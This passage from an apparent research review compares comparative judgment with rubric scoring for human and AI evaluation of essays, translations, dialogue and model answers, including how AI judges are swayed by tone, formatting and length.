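The reliability figures are even harder to compare, because the researchers calculated them differently for marks and for comparisons. Using ordinary marking as the outside measure might also have favoured methods that resemble it. But Walland and Benton report that a follow-up study scored the second essay by comparison instead, and that comparison on the first essay predicted that score no better.

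### Why adaptive pairing looks so reliable

In the study of 150 essays, adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. Yet its scores had lower correlations with both outside measures. The usual statistic for comparative judgment, called scale separation reliability, explains how this can happen:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores).

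Anything that spreads the scores out can raise the reliability figure, even if the order doesn't improve. Suppose the average squared error is 0.65. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.52, reliability is 1 − 0.65/1.52², or 0.72. If the standard deviation is 4.65, reliability is 1 − 0.65/4.65², or 0.97.

Those two standard deviations come from real analyses of the 150 essays. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) report a standard deviation of 4.65 for the adaptive comparisons alone. It fell to 1.52 when they combined the adaptive and random comparisons with extra comparisons on 20 of the essays.

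Adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread of scores because it makes early luck hard to correct. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by chance. The software then tends to pair early winners with each other and early losers with each other. Because essays from the two groups are seldom compared, later results do little to close the false gap between them. Within the top group, each win also counts as a win over a strong opponent. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) found in simulations that this process could produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

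Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured how much adaptivity inflates reliability by having judges compare a subset of the essays in every possible pairing. This put the reliability at 0.82 instead of 0.97.

Corrections can reduce the adaptive spread, but the right strength depends on how adaptive the schedule was. The correction that Hamilton and Tawn describe as the most common pulls each essay's number of wins slightly towards half its comparisons, and it reduced the spread only from 4.60 to 3.76. They had more success giving every essay half an extra win and half an extra loss, divided evenly among all the other essays. This reduced the spread to 1.43, within the range that different corrections gave for the combined data, but the same setting shrank the scores from random pairs too much.

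Hamilton and Tawn still regard adaptive pairing as more efficient in principle, because close contests are more informative. An inflated reliability can lead an evaluator to stop collecting judgments too early, though the resulting order may still be right. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, reported that those scores correlated with ordinary marks at only 0.63. Noise in the marks must explain some of that disagreement, but 0.97 is still a poor guide to how trustworthy the ranking was.

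### Evidence in favour of comparison

The best case for comparison at equal effort comes from the same report by Holmes and colleagues, who worked for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. They studied 60 answers to each of three history questions from AS level, the stage after GCSE. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners compared the answers, using a diagram of the qualities of a good answer instead of the mark scheme. In a parallel study, six to eight examiners had marked the answers in the ordinary way.

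The researchers looked most closely at one of the questions, using the students' marks on a second history paper as the outside measure. A single examiner's marks correlated at about 0.47 with that paper, and the average of two examiners' marks at about 0.54. Comparison matched single marking with about 4.2 comparisons per answer and double marking with about 5.0. Each comparison covers two answers, so at 5 minutes per comparison, matching double marking takes 12.5 minutes per answer. The researchers estimated that double marking itself would take up to 30 minutes per answer.

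They didn't record how long marking took. They assumed it took about as long as a separate ranking task, which the examiners remembered as taking roughly 15 minutes per answer. This assumption could be quite wrong without changing the result, because five comparisons would take less time than double marking as long as one mark took more than about 6 minutes.

The small number of comparisons is a bigger concern. With about four per answer, the statistical model was close to failing, and Holmes and colleagues say examiners would need extra comparisons as a safety margin. The saving also depends on the difference between correlations of about 0.48 and 0.55 among 60 students, and the standard error of a single correlation with that many students is about 0.1.

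In both Walland and Benton's study of history essays and Benton and Gallacher's study of English essays, four comparisons per essay predicted about as well as one ordinary mark. But matching double marking took about 5 comparisons for the history essays and about 13 for the English essays. The difference may be due to the subject, the instructions or chance.

In an American study, *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016), judges took 94 seconds per comparison and 119 seconds per rubric score. Comparison reached a reliability above 0.80 with about nine judgments per essay, and its scores correlated slightly better than rubric scores with a multiple-choice writing test. But nine comparisons take about 7 minutes per essay, with each comparison's time split between its two essays, and judges could give three or four rubric scores in that time.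 To win at equal effort, comparison would have to beat the average of those rubric scores rather than a single one.

Comparison can also work on long texts of similar quality. Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024), in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, tested it on essays by intermediate to advanced learners of English, averaging about 570 words in one experiment and 610 in the other. The judges were volunteers, mostly from applied linguistics, and their only instruction was to choose the more advanced piece of writing. Reliability reached 0.82 in both experiments, even though the second mixed five essay topics. The rubric scores combined three raters' marks, adjusted for each rater's severity, and correlated with the comparison results at 0.67 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second.

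These essays needed 20 to 25 comparisons each to reach a reliability of 0.80. An earlier study that Thwaites and colleagues cite reached about 0.90 with roughly 11 comparisons per text, but its essays were shorter and varied more in quality. They suspect that the narrower range of quality in their own essays mattered more than the length, but their experiments can't separate the two. The study shows that comparison can work on difficult material, but it didn't measure whether comparison takes less time than rubric scoring.

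### What carries over to generated text

Evaluators of generated text face the same choice between a few careful judgments and many quick ones. Several quick scores from different people, corrected for how severe each scorer is, would compete better with comparison than one detailed rubric score would.

The time figures may not carry over to AI-generated text, though. Walland and Benton's examiners had all marked GCSE English for at least three years, and their levels-only scheme was a simplified version of one they already knew. Scoring AI-written legal advice would first require writing, teaching and checking a new rubric, and the judging times don't include that work. If every prompt needs its own rubric, comparison could take less work overall even when it takes more minutes per text. Steedle and Ferrara also point out that comparison may need less training, which makes it easier to recruit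 many judges.

Generated text avoids the complication of handwriting. No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* describes 60 Australian pupils who took a handwritten test judged by comparison and a typed national test scored with a rubric. Six of them did poorly on the handwritten test but better on the typed one, and poor handwriting seemed to be part of the reason for some of the six. The company sells comparative judgment, and the two tests differed in more than the judging method, so these results are weak evidence about which method handwriting affects more.

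The range of quality may matter most. Students in a national exam vary widely, but the leading AI systems may write answers that are very close in quality, which lowers reliability. If the true variance is 4 and the error variance is 0.5, reliability is 4/4.5, or 0.89. If the spread in quality halves, the true variance falls to 1 and reliability to 1/1.5, or 0.67, even with equally careful judges. Restoring it to 0.89 would take about four times as many scores, or somewhat fewer than four times as many comparisons, because more of them would be close contests, which are more informative. The 10 to 20 comparisons per text that were enough for school essays may therefore be far too few to separate similar systems.

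## What have tests with human judges of generated text found?

People have compared the two methods more systematically on machine translation than on other generated text. Judges can check a translation against its source, and one annual campaign has switched between scores and rankings several times. Studies of chatbots and general-purpose assistants are harder to interpret. None of these experiments has an outside measure like the exam marks in the essay studies, so most can show whether the methods agree but not which one is right.

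### Why WMT keeps changing its method

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge competing translation systems every year. In 2006, the judges scored fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) on five-point scales. In 2007, WMT switched to ranking five translations of the same sentence or phrase, to get judges to agree more with each other and with themselves. It returned to scores in 2016 with direct assessment, in which a judge gives each translation a number from 0 to 100.

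*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that direct assessment is reliable when each translation gets at least 15 judgments. As systems improved, however, direct assessment ranked high-quality human translations below machine output, which researchers regarded as a mistake. In 2021, WMT therefore brought in expert annotators, who saw the surrounding text and used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In MQM, annotators highlight each error, categorize it and label it major or minor, and a formula converts these marks into a penalty score.

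MQM is expensive, and annotators often disagree about where an error begins and how serious it is. The overview paper for WMT's 2024 campaign introduced a cheaper method, error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The 2025 campaign used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest (Kocmi et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

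WMT (2026) announced "contrastive" human evaluation as one of its largest changes for 2026. Judges still mark errors and give each translation an absolute score from 0 to 100, but they now see three translations on the screen at once, according to WMT's description of its score-prediction task (2026).

This history doesn't show which method is better, because WMT often changed the judges, the context or the criteria at the same time as the type of judgment. The 2021 change also relied on the assumption that a good human translation should rank above a machine's, which is less certain now. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translation systems score higher than the human reference on measures of accuracy. It also finds that different scoring protocols rank the systems differently, so returning to scores did not give WMT a single agreed order.

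### Marking errors alone, marking them side by side, and ranking

Song and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time. They used news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, with 377 passages translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not clearly separate. Professional translators, eight for Chinese and ten for German, judged the translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking errors. In the last task, they could also answer "much better" or "about the same".

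The same three translators judged each translation under all three methods. The second method differs from the first only in what the judge sees, and the third replaces the second's separate error marks with an overall impression. The ranking scores were simple averages, with a penalty of 2 for a much worse translation and 1 for a worse one, so they did not use a Bradley–Terry model.

Agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It measures whether translators agreed on which translation was better, with a tie as a third answer. The results leave out the passages judged by one Chinese translator who marked far more errors than the others, leaving 220 passages in the Chinese set.

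| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Agreement between translators was low with every method, and ranking translations barely improved it over marking errors in one translation at a time. Agreement rose most when translators saw both texts and still marked the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who only rank have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and that they do this differently from one another. The result gives little support to the idea that choosing instead of scoring makes people much more consistent by itself.

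The side-by-side display had a clearer effect on errors that two translations shared. In the Chinese–English set, translators marked shared errors in the same place 27% of the time when they worked on one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they worked side by side. In the English–German set, the figures were 45% and 79%. A translator who sees the translations separately may mark an error in one and overlook the same error in the other, so the two are rated differently. This probably explains why marking one at a time produced so few ties.

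Some of that improvement may have come from experience. The translators marked errors one at a time in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024. Their consistency also rose by 18 to 20 percentage points for systems they never saw side by side. Song and colleagues think making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general, but another year of practice or familiarity with the texts could have had the same effect. Subtracting this general rise leaves roughly 16 to 21 points attributable to the side-by-side display.

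All three methods put the two systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs, which is strong agreement for systems this close in quality. By comparison, error marking reversed the automatic metric's order in six of the ten. The methods agreed much less on individual passages. Marking errors in one translation at a time gave the same result as ranking, counting ties, for only 57% of Chinese–English comparisons and 54% of English–German ones. As with AI judges, many disagreements about single texts cancel out when systems are ranked.

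The one exception was a pair of online English–German systems. Both kinds of error marking put ONLINE-A significantly ahead, while ranking put ONLINE-Y ahead, but not significantly. This pair tied in 37% of ranking judgments, compared with 29% when translators marked errors side by side and 17% when they marked one translation at a time. Song and colleagues conclude that ranking is too coarse to pick up subtle differences.

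That may be true of this pair, but ranking found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs, while each kind of error marking found them in only six. For two of the pairs, only ranking found a significant difference. The translators may have noticed real differences in style that no single error captured, or they may have shared an irrelevant preference. The experiment had no outside standard for telling which explanation is right.

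A ranking also doesn't show why one translation was judged worse than another, or whether the better one was good. Translators found more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English set when they marked translations side by side than when they worked on one at a time. They had previously put some of these errors in another category, but when Song and colleagues checked 50 passages from one system, they found many that the translators had not marked at all before. They estimate that ranking costs about a third less than MQM, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who needs only the order of the systems.

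### Scores with several translations on the screen

If comparison helps because judges see alternatives, they may get that benefit without having to choose a winner. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a professional human translator. Professional translators saw one to four translations at a time, marked errors, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with written descriptions of the scores. Because the type of judgment, the criteria and the averaging stayed the same, the study isolates the effect of showing translations together better than most do.

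The researchers had different translators judge the same texts, and they inserted duplicates to see whether individual translators repeated their own scores:

| | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 78 | 55 | 54 | 59 |
| Average gap between two translators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap between a translator's own two scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
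| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing translators three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and brought different translators' scores closest together. But it did not make individual translators more consistent. Their own scores differed by 10.5 points with three translations and 9.7 with one.

Translators also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on the screen, so the time saving per marked error was only 13%. Zouhar and colleagues argue that an error in one translation helps judges notice errors in another, but the lower counts don't support this. Judges may have marked fewer false errors or been less thorough.

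The order of the systems changed little. Showing three translations instead of one preserved the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of systems, a Kendall's tau of 0.82, and showing four gave the same order as showing three. The most noticeable change was that the human translation rose from fifth when judges saw one translation at a time to third when they saw three or four. Its gap to the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9 when judges saw three. Perhaps the human translator's strengths are easier to see beside machine translations. But the test had only 97 passages and no independent measure of quality, so the order with one translation at a time could be the better one.

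Seeing other translations can also distort a judge's scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. Zouhar and colleagues consider this negligible because they combined systems at random, so each system appeared beside both strong and weak ones. In 2026, however, WMT planned to use dynamic sampling to decide how much to evaluate each system. If that puts strong systems together more often, their averages could fall slightly. This would matter only for near-ties, such as Gemini's lead of 0.6 points over the second system in the test with three translations.

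Both translation experiments suggest that evaluators should decide separately whether to show the judge other texts and whether to make the judge choose between them. An evaluator can show several texts and still collect scores.

### Dialogue: the best method depended on the difference

Judges can assess a chatbot reply by reply or over a whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared evaluation methods on BlenderBot, a now obsolete family of chatbots. They assumed that one version, BlenderBot3B, was the best and checked how often each method favoured it over three others: one without its minimum reply length, one that was much smaller, and one with no fine-tuning on conversations.

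Crowdworkers either chose between two possible replies at each turn of a live chat or chose between two complete conversations. In the single-chatbot methods, they marked each reply as good or not and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. These are BlenderBot3B's win rates when the question was which chatbot people would prefer to talk to:

| BlenderBot3B compared with | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Marks at each turn | Rating of the conversation |
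|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Comparison was much more sensitive to the difference in reply length, probably because people could see it at a glance. This is an advantage only if the longer replies were better and didn't just look better. Choosing at each turn worked best in comparisons with the version without fine-tuning, whose replies often made little sense in context. People could easily spot such replies mid-conversation when they had a sensible alternative.

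Single ratings did slightly better at telling apart the two chatbots that differed in size. But an earlier test had found no significant difference between those two, so a method that gives the larger one a higher win rate is not clearly more accurate.

How Smith and colleagues combined the choices also affected the results. For the per-turn comparisons, they ignored the first reply and counted whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns as the winner of the conversation. Counting every turn equally would have changed the first column to 63%, 48% and 80%. Choosing at each turn would still beat a single rating for the first and third pairs, but by a smaller margin.

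Single ratings also depended strongly on the day, possibly because different crowdworkers were available, so Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings of all four chatbots simultaneously. Comparing a new system's ratings with an older system's ratings from a month earlier could therefore be misleading. In a pairwise test, the same person judges both systems at the same time.

### Ratings and choices from the same study

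An earlier dialogue study, Liang, Zou and Yu's *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), looked at individual conversations instead of averages. It used 3,608 conversations that users of Amazon's Alexa had rated from 1 to 5, 44% of which had the top score. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs, and their choices contradicted the users' ratings in roughly a third. The disagreement rate was 45% when the ratings differed by one point and 16% when they differed by four. Because users gave the ratings and experts made the comparisons, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the difference in method.

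Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and choices from human annotators for the same AI answers to everyday instructions. Annotators rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices and compared the results on 500 pairs:

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
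|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which is why the paper's headline claim is that they disagree about 60% of the time. In most of those disagreements, however, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both gave a winner.

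People using the same method disagreed about as much. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point whenever only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63%. The two calculations compare different sets of judgments, so they aren't exactly equivalent, but ordinary disagreement between people could still account for much of the inconsistency that the paper attributes to the two methods.

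There is some evidence that annotators also applied different standards when comparing answers than when rating them separately. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately gave the dense one a low score, partly because they thought it ignored the instructions. Annotators may have focused on style when they saw a livelier alternative and on the instructions when they saw one answer alone.

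Whether people rated answers or chose between them also affected how systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its pairwise choices. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from the same AI model, then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people made pairwise choices, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people gave ratings, the rating-trained model's picks led by 0.7 points. The order reversed, but this lead is so small that the main effect of using ratings was that the difference seen in pairwise choices nearly disappeared.

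The gap between methods can be much wider in expert writing. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers recovered the built-in order of legal texts far better by choosing between texts than by scoring them on itemised rubrics. In Song and colleagues' study, translators reached nearly the same order by choosing between translations as by marking errors. The criteria may explain part of this difference. Translation researchers have refined their error categories over many years, and an error usually makes a translation worse. An item in a new legal rubric may be correct but have little effect on which document a lawyer would rather use. The 2022 story experiment offers less guidance on creative writing because its reference order was uncertain.

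### Do people give the same answer twice?

Some ratings seem almost arbitrary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset of human scores for AI answers. One person saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A person's scores can also vary when there is more to judge, as when another annotator gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

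Their 44 examples of identical content had an average gap of 35 points, but this is not typical of repeated ratings because the researchers included only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by at least that much, which is the nearest figure to a general rate.

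People's choices can also change when they judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers to their own earlier questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

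If a person's two choices are independent and ties are ignored, a repeat rate of 68% means that the person makes their usual choice about 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One choice is therefore a poor label for a pair. With only 75 pairs from ten people, the true repeat rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

These figures don't show whether choices or scores are more stable, because they measure different things. The 20% refers to changes of at least 15 points, while the 68% refers to choices that stayed on the same side. A large change in scores can leave the order unchanged. If someone scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday and 55 and 35 on Thursday, both scores have dropped by 25 points, but the same answer is still ahead. If the scores are 61 and 60, a change of two points in one of them can reverse the order.

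The studies also used different material. The PRISM reanalysis included greetings, which give people little to evaluate. The pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from a set that an AI model had selected because the answers differed substantially, which should have made them easier to judge consistently. A fair test would have the same people score and compare the same texts, then repeat both tasks after the same interval. It would count how often each method reversed the order.

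Training and clear scales probably help judges score consistently. In the Japanese translation test, when professional translators saw one translation at a time, their repeated scores differed by about 10 points on average, half the gap between two translators' scores. But the repeats were part of the same task, and translators could go back to earlier screens, so this was an easier test of consistency than asking again after three days.

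Repeating judgments removes instability only if it is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts to AI systems from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But high ratings could also cause consistency, because someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then select for severe ones, and the new majority would not necessarily be more accurate.

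## Which irrelevant features mislead each method?

A distractor feature is a property of a text that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but still sways the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives the example of a question about what happens if you leave a phone charging after it reaches 100%. The correct answer states plainly that nothing in particular happens, while the false answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as proof that the phone dies. A judge who treats citations as a sign of quality will prefer the false answer.

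### Why more judgments don't help

Suppose text A is better than text B by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so A should win 62% of comparisons. B has a confident tone, which adds 0.8 to its perceived quality. B now seems 0.3 better than A, so a single vote wrongly favors B 57% of the time. The majority is wrong more often as votes are added: 77% of the time with 25 votes, 93% with 101, and 99.9% with 401.

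Averaging scores doesn't remove the effect of tone. If A is better by 0.5 points but tone adds 0.8 to every score that B receives, B's average lead converges to 0.3. Rubric scoring is safer than comparative judgment only if tone has less effect on a judge who reads one text at a time.

The bias also has to differ between texts to change their order. If every system wrote in the same confident tone, the extra 0.8 would cancel out. If only some systems do, tone can reverse any true lead smaller than 0.8, so systems of similar quality are the most likely to be ranked in the wrong order.

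### Confident tone, flattery and elaborate language

Tripathi and colleagues tested three distractor features: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordier and more complex language) and sycophancy (flattery and exaggerated politeness). Their judges were four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The judges either scored a single answer from 1 to 7 or chose between two answers, with ties allowed. For each pair, the researchers combined the results from both presentation orders.

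The first dataset had 400 prompts adapted from IFEval. Each prompt contained a question and three formatting instructions that software can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. The researchers took answers that followed all three instructions and added a distractor feature without breaking any of them. They told the judges to decide only which answer followed the instructions better and not to let length influence them. The correct verdict was therefore always a tie, but when comparing the two versions, the judges still tended to prefer the one with the distractor.

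The second dataset, MT-Bench, has open-ended questions with no checkable answer. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor feature to the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

In this table, the flip rates come from MT-Bench and are averages over the three features. The tie rates come from the checkable set, where every pair should have tied.

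| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, choices | Ties, scores | Ties, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Choices flipped about four times as often as scores, and larger judges were no more resistant than small ones. The three features had almost the same effect on choices, at 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. This similarity is a little suspicious because some of the MT-Bench answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have made them more fluent whichever feature it was adding. Tripathi and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer, so the flip rates may include the effect of this general polishing. A neutral rewrite by the same model would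 have shown how large that effect was.

### Are scores robust or just insensitive?

A judge that gives most texts the same score will rarely reverse their order, however the texts are changed. If a confident tone raises a lower-scoring text into a tie with another, the tone has helped that text, but the order has not reversed.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose tone sways scores and choices equally, but the judge gives equal scores to 75% of pairs both before and after the rewrite. Only the other 25% can flip. If 35% of those do, the overall flip rate is about 9%, which matches the rate Tripathi and colleagues found for scores. They report tie rates only for the checkable set, so their data can't rule out this explanation for MT-Bench.

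Scores often tie on ordinary answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs, but called only 3.9% of them ties when it compared the answers directly. If each tie counts as half right, its scores were 60.5% accurate and its direct comparisons were 80.6% accurate. With a tie rate of 60%, the same calculation gives a flip rate of 14%, so ties would explain most, but not all, of the gap between 35% and 9%. This estimate is only a rough guide because GPT-5 is a much stronger judge than the four that Tripathi and colleagues tested.

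Another of their experiments is evidence against pure insensitivity. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the worse answer more assertive. The two larger judges then chose correctly much less often, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of their scores hardly changed, so they could still tell good answers from bad when scoring. But breaking even one of three instructions is a clear fault, and ordinary answers often differ more subtly.

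Their ranking experiment suggests the opposite. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked systems more assertive and recalculated the rankings, those systems rose sharply in the ranking based on choices but much less in the one based on scores. But according to the paper, the lowest three under scoring included GPT-4, so Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model, ranked above it. If that is right, the score-based ranking was stable but already badly wrong before the answers were changed.

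Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide better evidence that scores can be truly robust. They tested older AI judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label:

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, choices | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, choices |
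|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every adversarial pair had a better answer, so a judge could not do well by missing the differences. The researchers also weighted the scores by the judge's probabilities, which makes exact ties rare. Scores were still more accurate than choices for all four judges. The advantage was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were less accurate than chance, and asking it to choose again would mostly have produced the same mistakes.

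On ordinary pairs, choices did better than scores by 5 to 17 points. Ties probably explain part of that gap again, because the researchers used the plain scores here.

A cleaner experiment would vary quality and tone independently. Researchers could take answers that follow between none and three of the instructions, have one model write a neutral and a confident version of each, and ask the same judge for both scores and choices. For each method, they could then estimate

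perceived lead = a × (lead in instructions followed) + b × (lead in confidence).

The ratio b/a is the number of followed instructions that a confident tone is worth to the judge. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.6 for choices, while a is 0.25 and b is 0.15 for scores. The scores would flip less often, but tone would be worth 0.6 of an instruction under both methods, and both would converge on the same order. If b for scores were only 0.03, tone would be worth 0.12 of an instruction, and scoring would be more robust to tone than choosing. Measuring this requires fine-grained scores, because rounding could hide the effect of tone.

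In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of irrelevant cues such as loudness on AI judges of speech was clearest when the judges compared two clips, and was often hidden when they scored each clip separately.

### Choosing between nearly equal texts

When two texts are almost equally good, even a slight bias can decide the vote. Suppose texts A and B are equally good, but B's tone makes it seem 0.3 points better, and the noise in each comparison is normally distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, B wins 62% of the votes. If a more consistent judge has a standard deviation of 0.1, B wins 99.9%. The average scores would show a lead of 0.3 points in both cases. A lopsided win rate may therefore mean that judges reliably notice a trivial difference.

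Yagubyan's judges compared pairs of good answers with very similar scores and could declare a tie. On about half the pairs, an average of 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other half. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Unstable verdicts are less dangerous to a ranking than stable ones. If a judge picks at random, repeated votes approach an even split, which is correct for two equal texts. Stable verdicts may reflect small real differences or a consistent bias toward an irrelevant feature, and repetition can't show which. A verdict that changes with the wording of the prompt is worse than ordinary noise, because an evaluator who uses one prompt throughout will never see it change.

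### Formatting and length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of formatting and length on five AI judges. Fifty pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Another fifty paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no substance. The correct verdict was always a tie, and the judges could give one. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge chose the first kind of text than the second:

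| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. A ranking by Llama would favour wordy systems, while one by Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers, might mildly penalise them. The judges only chose between answers, so these figures don't show whether scores would have been less affected.

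Length is sometimes relevant. On 25 pairs in which the shorter text was a cut-off version of the longer one, each of the five AI judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Headings can also help a reader, so two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs for comparison. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to measure human taste precisely, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the judges' preference was bias.

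### Biases in rubrics

Scoring one text at a time removes any effect of text order, but the scores in the rubric are still listed in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from a list of descriptions is a multiple-choice question. They gave six open-weight AI judges a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position equally often. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time.

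On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

For most of the judges, the bias was weaker with three or five options than with two or nine. With two options, Gemma 3 27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. The two-option tests used two-point scales with descriptions, so this result may not apply to the yes-or-no questions that many rubrics use.

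If the options always run from 1 to 5, a preference for the last one raises scores, as leniency would, without necessarily changing the order of texts. It can still distort the order if it affects doubtful cases more than clear ones. Listing the options in ascending order for some systems and descending order for others would create a gap in scores between the two groups.

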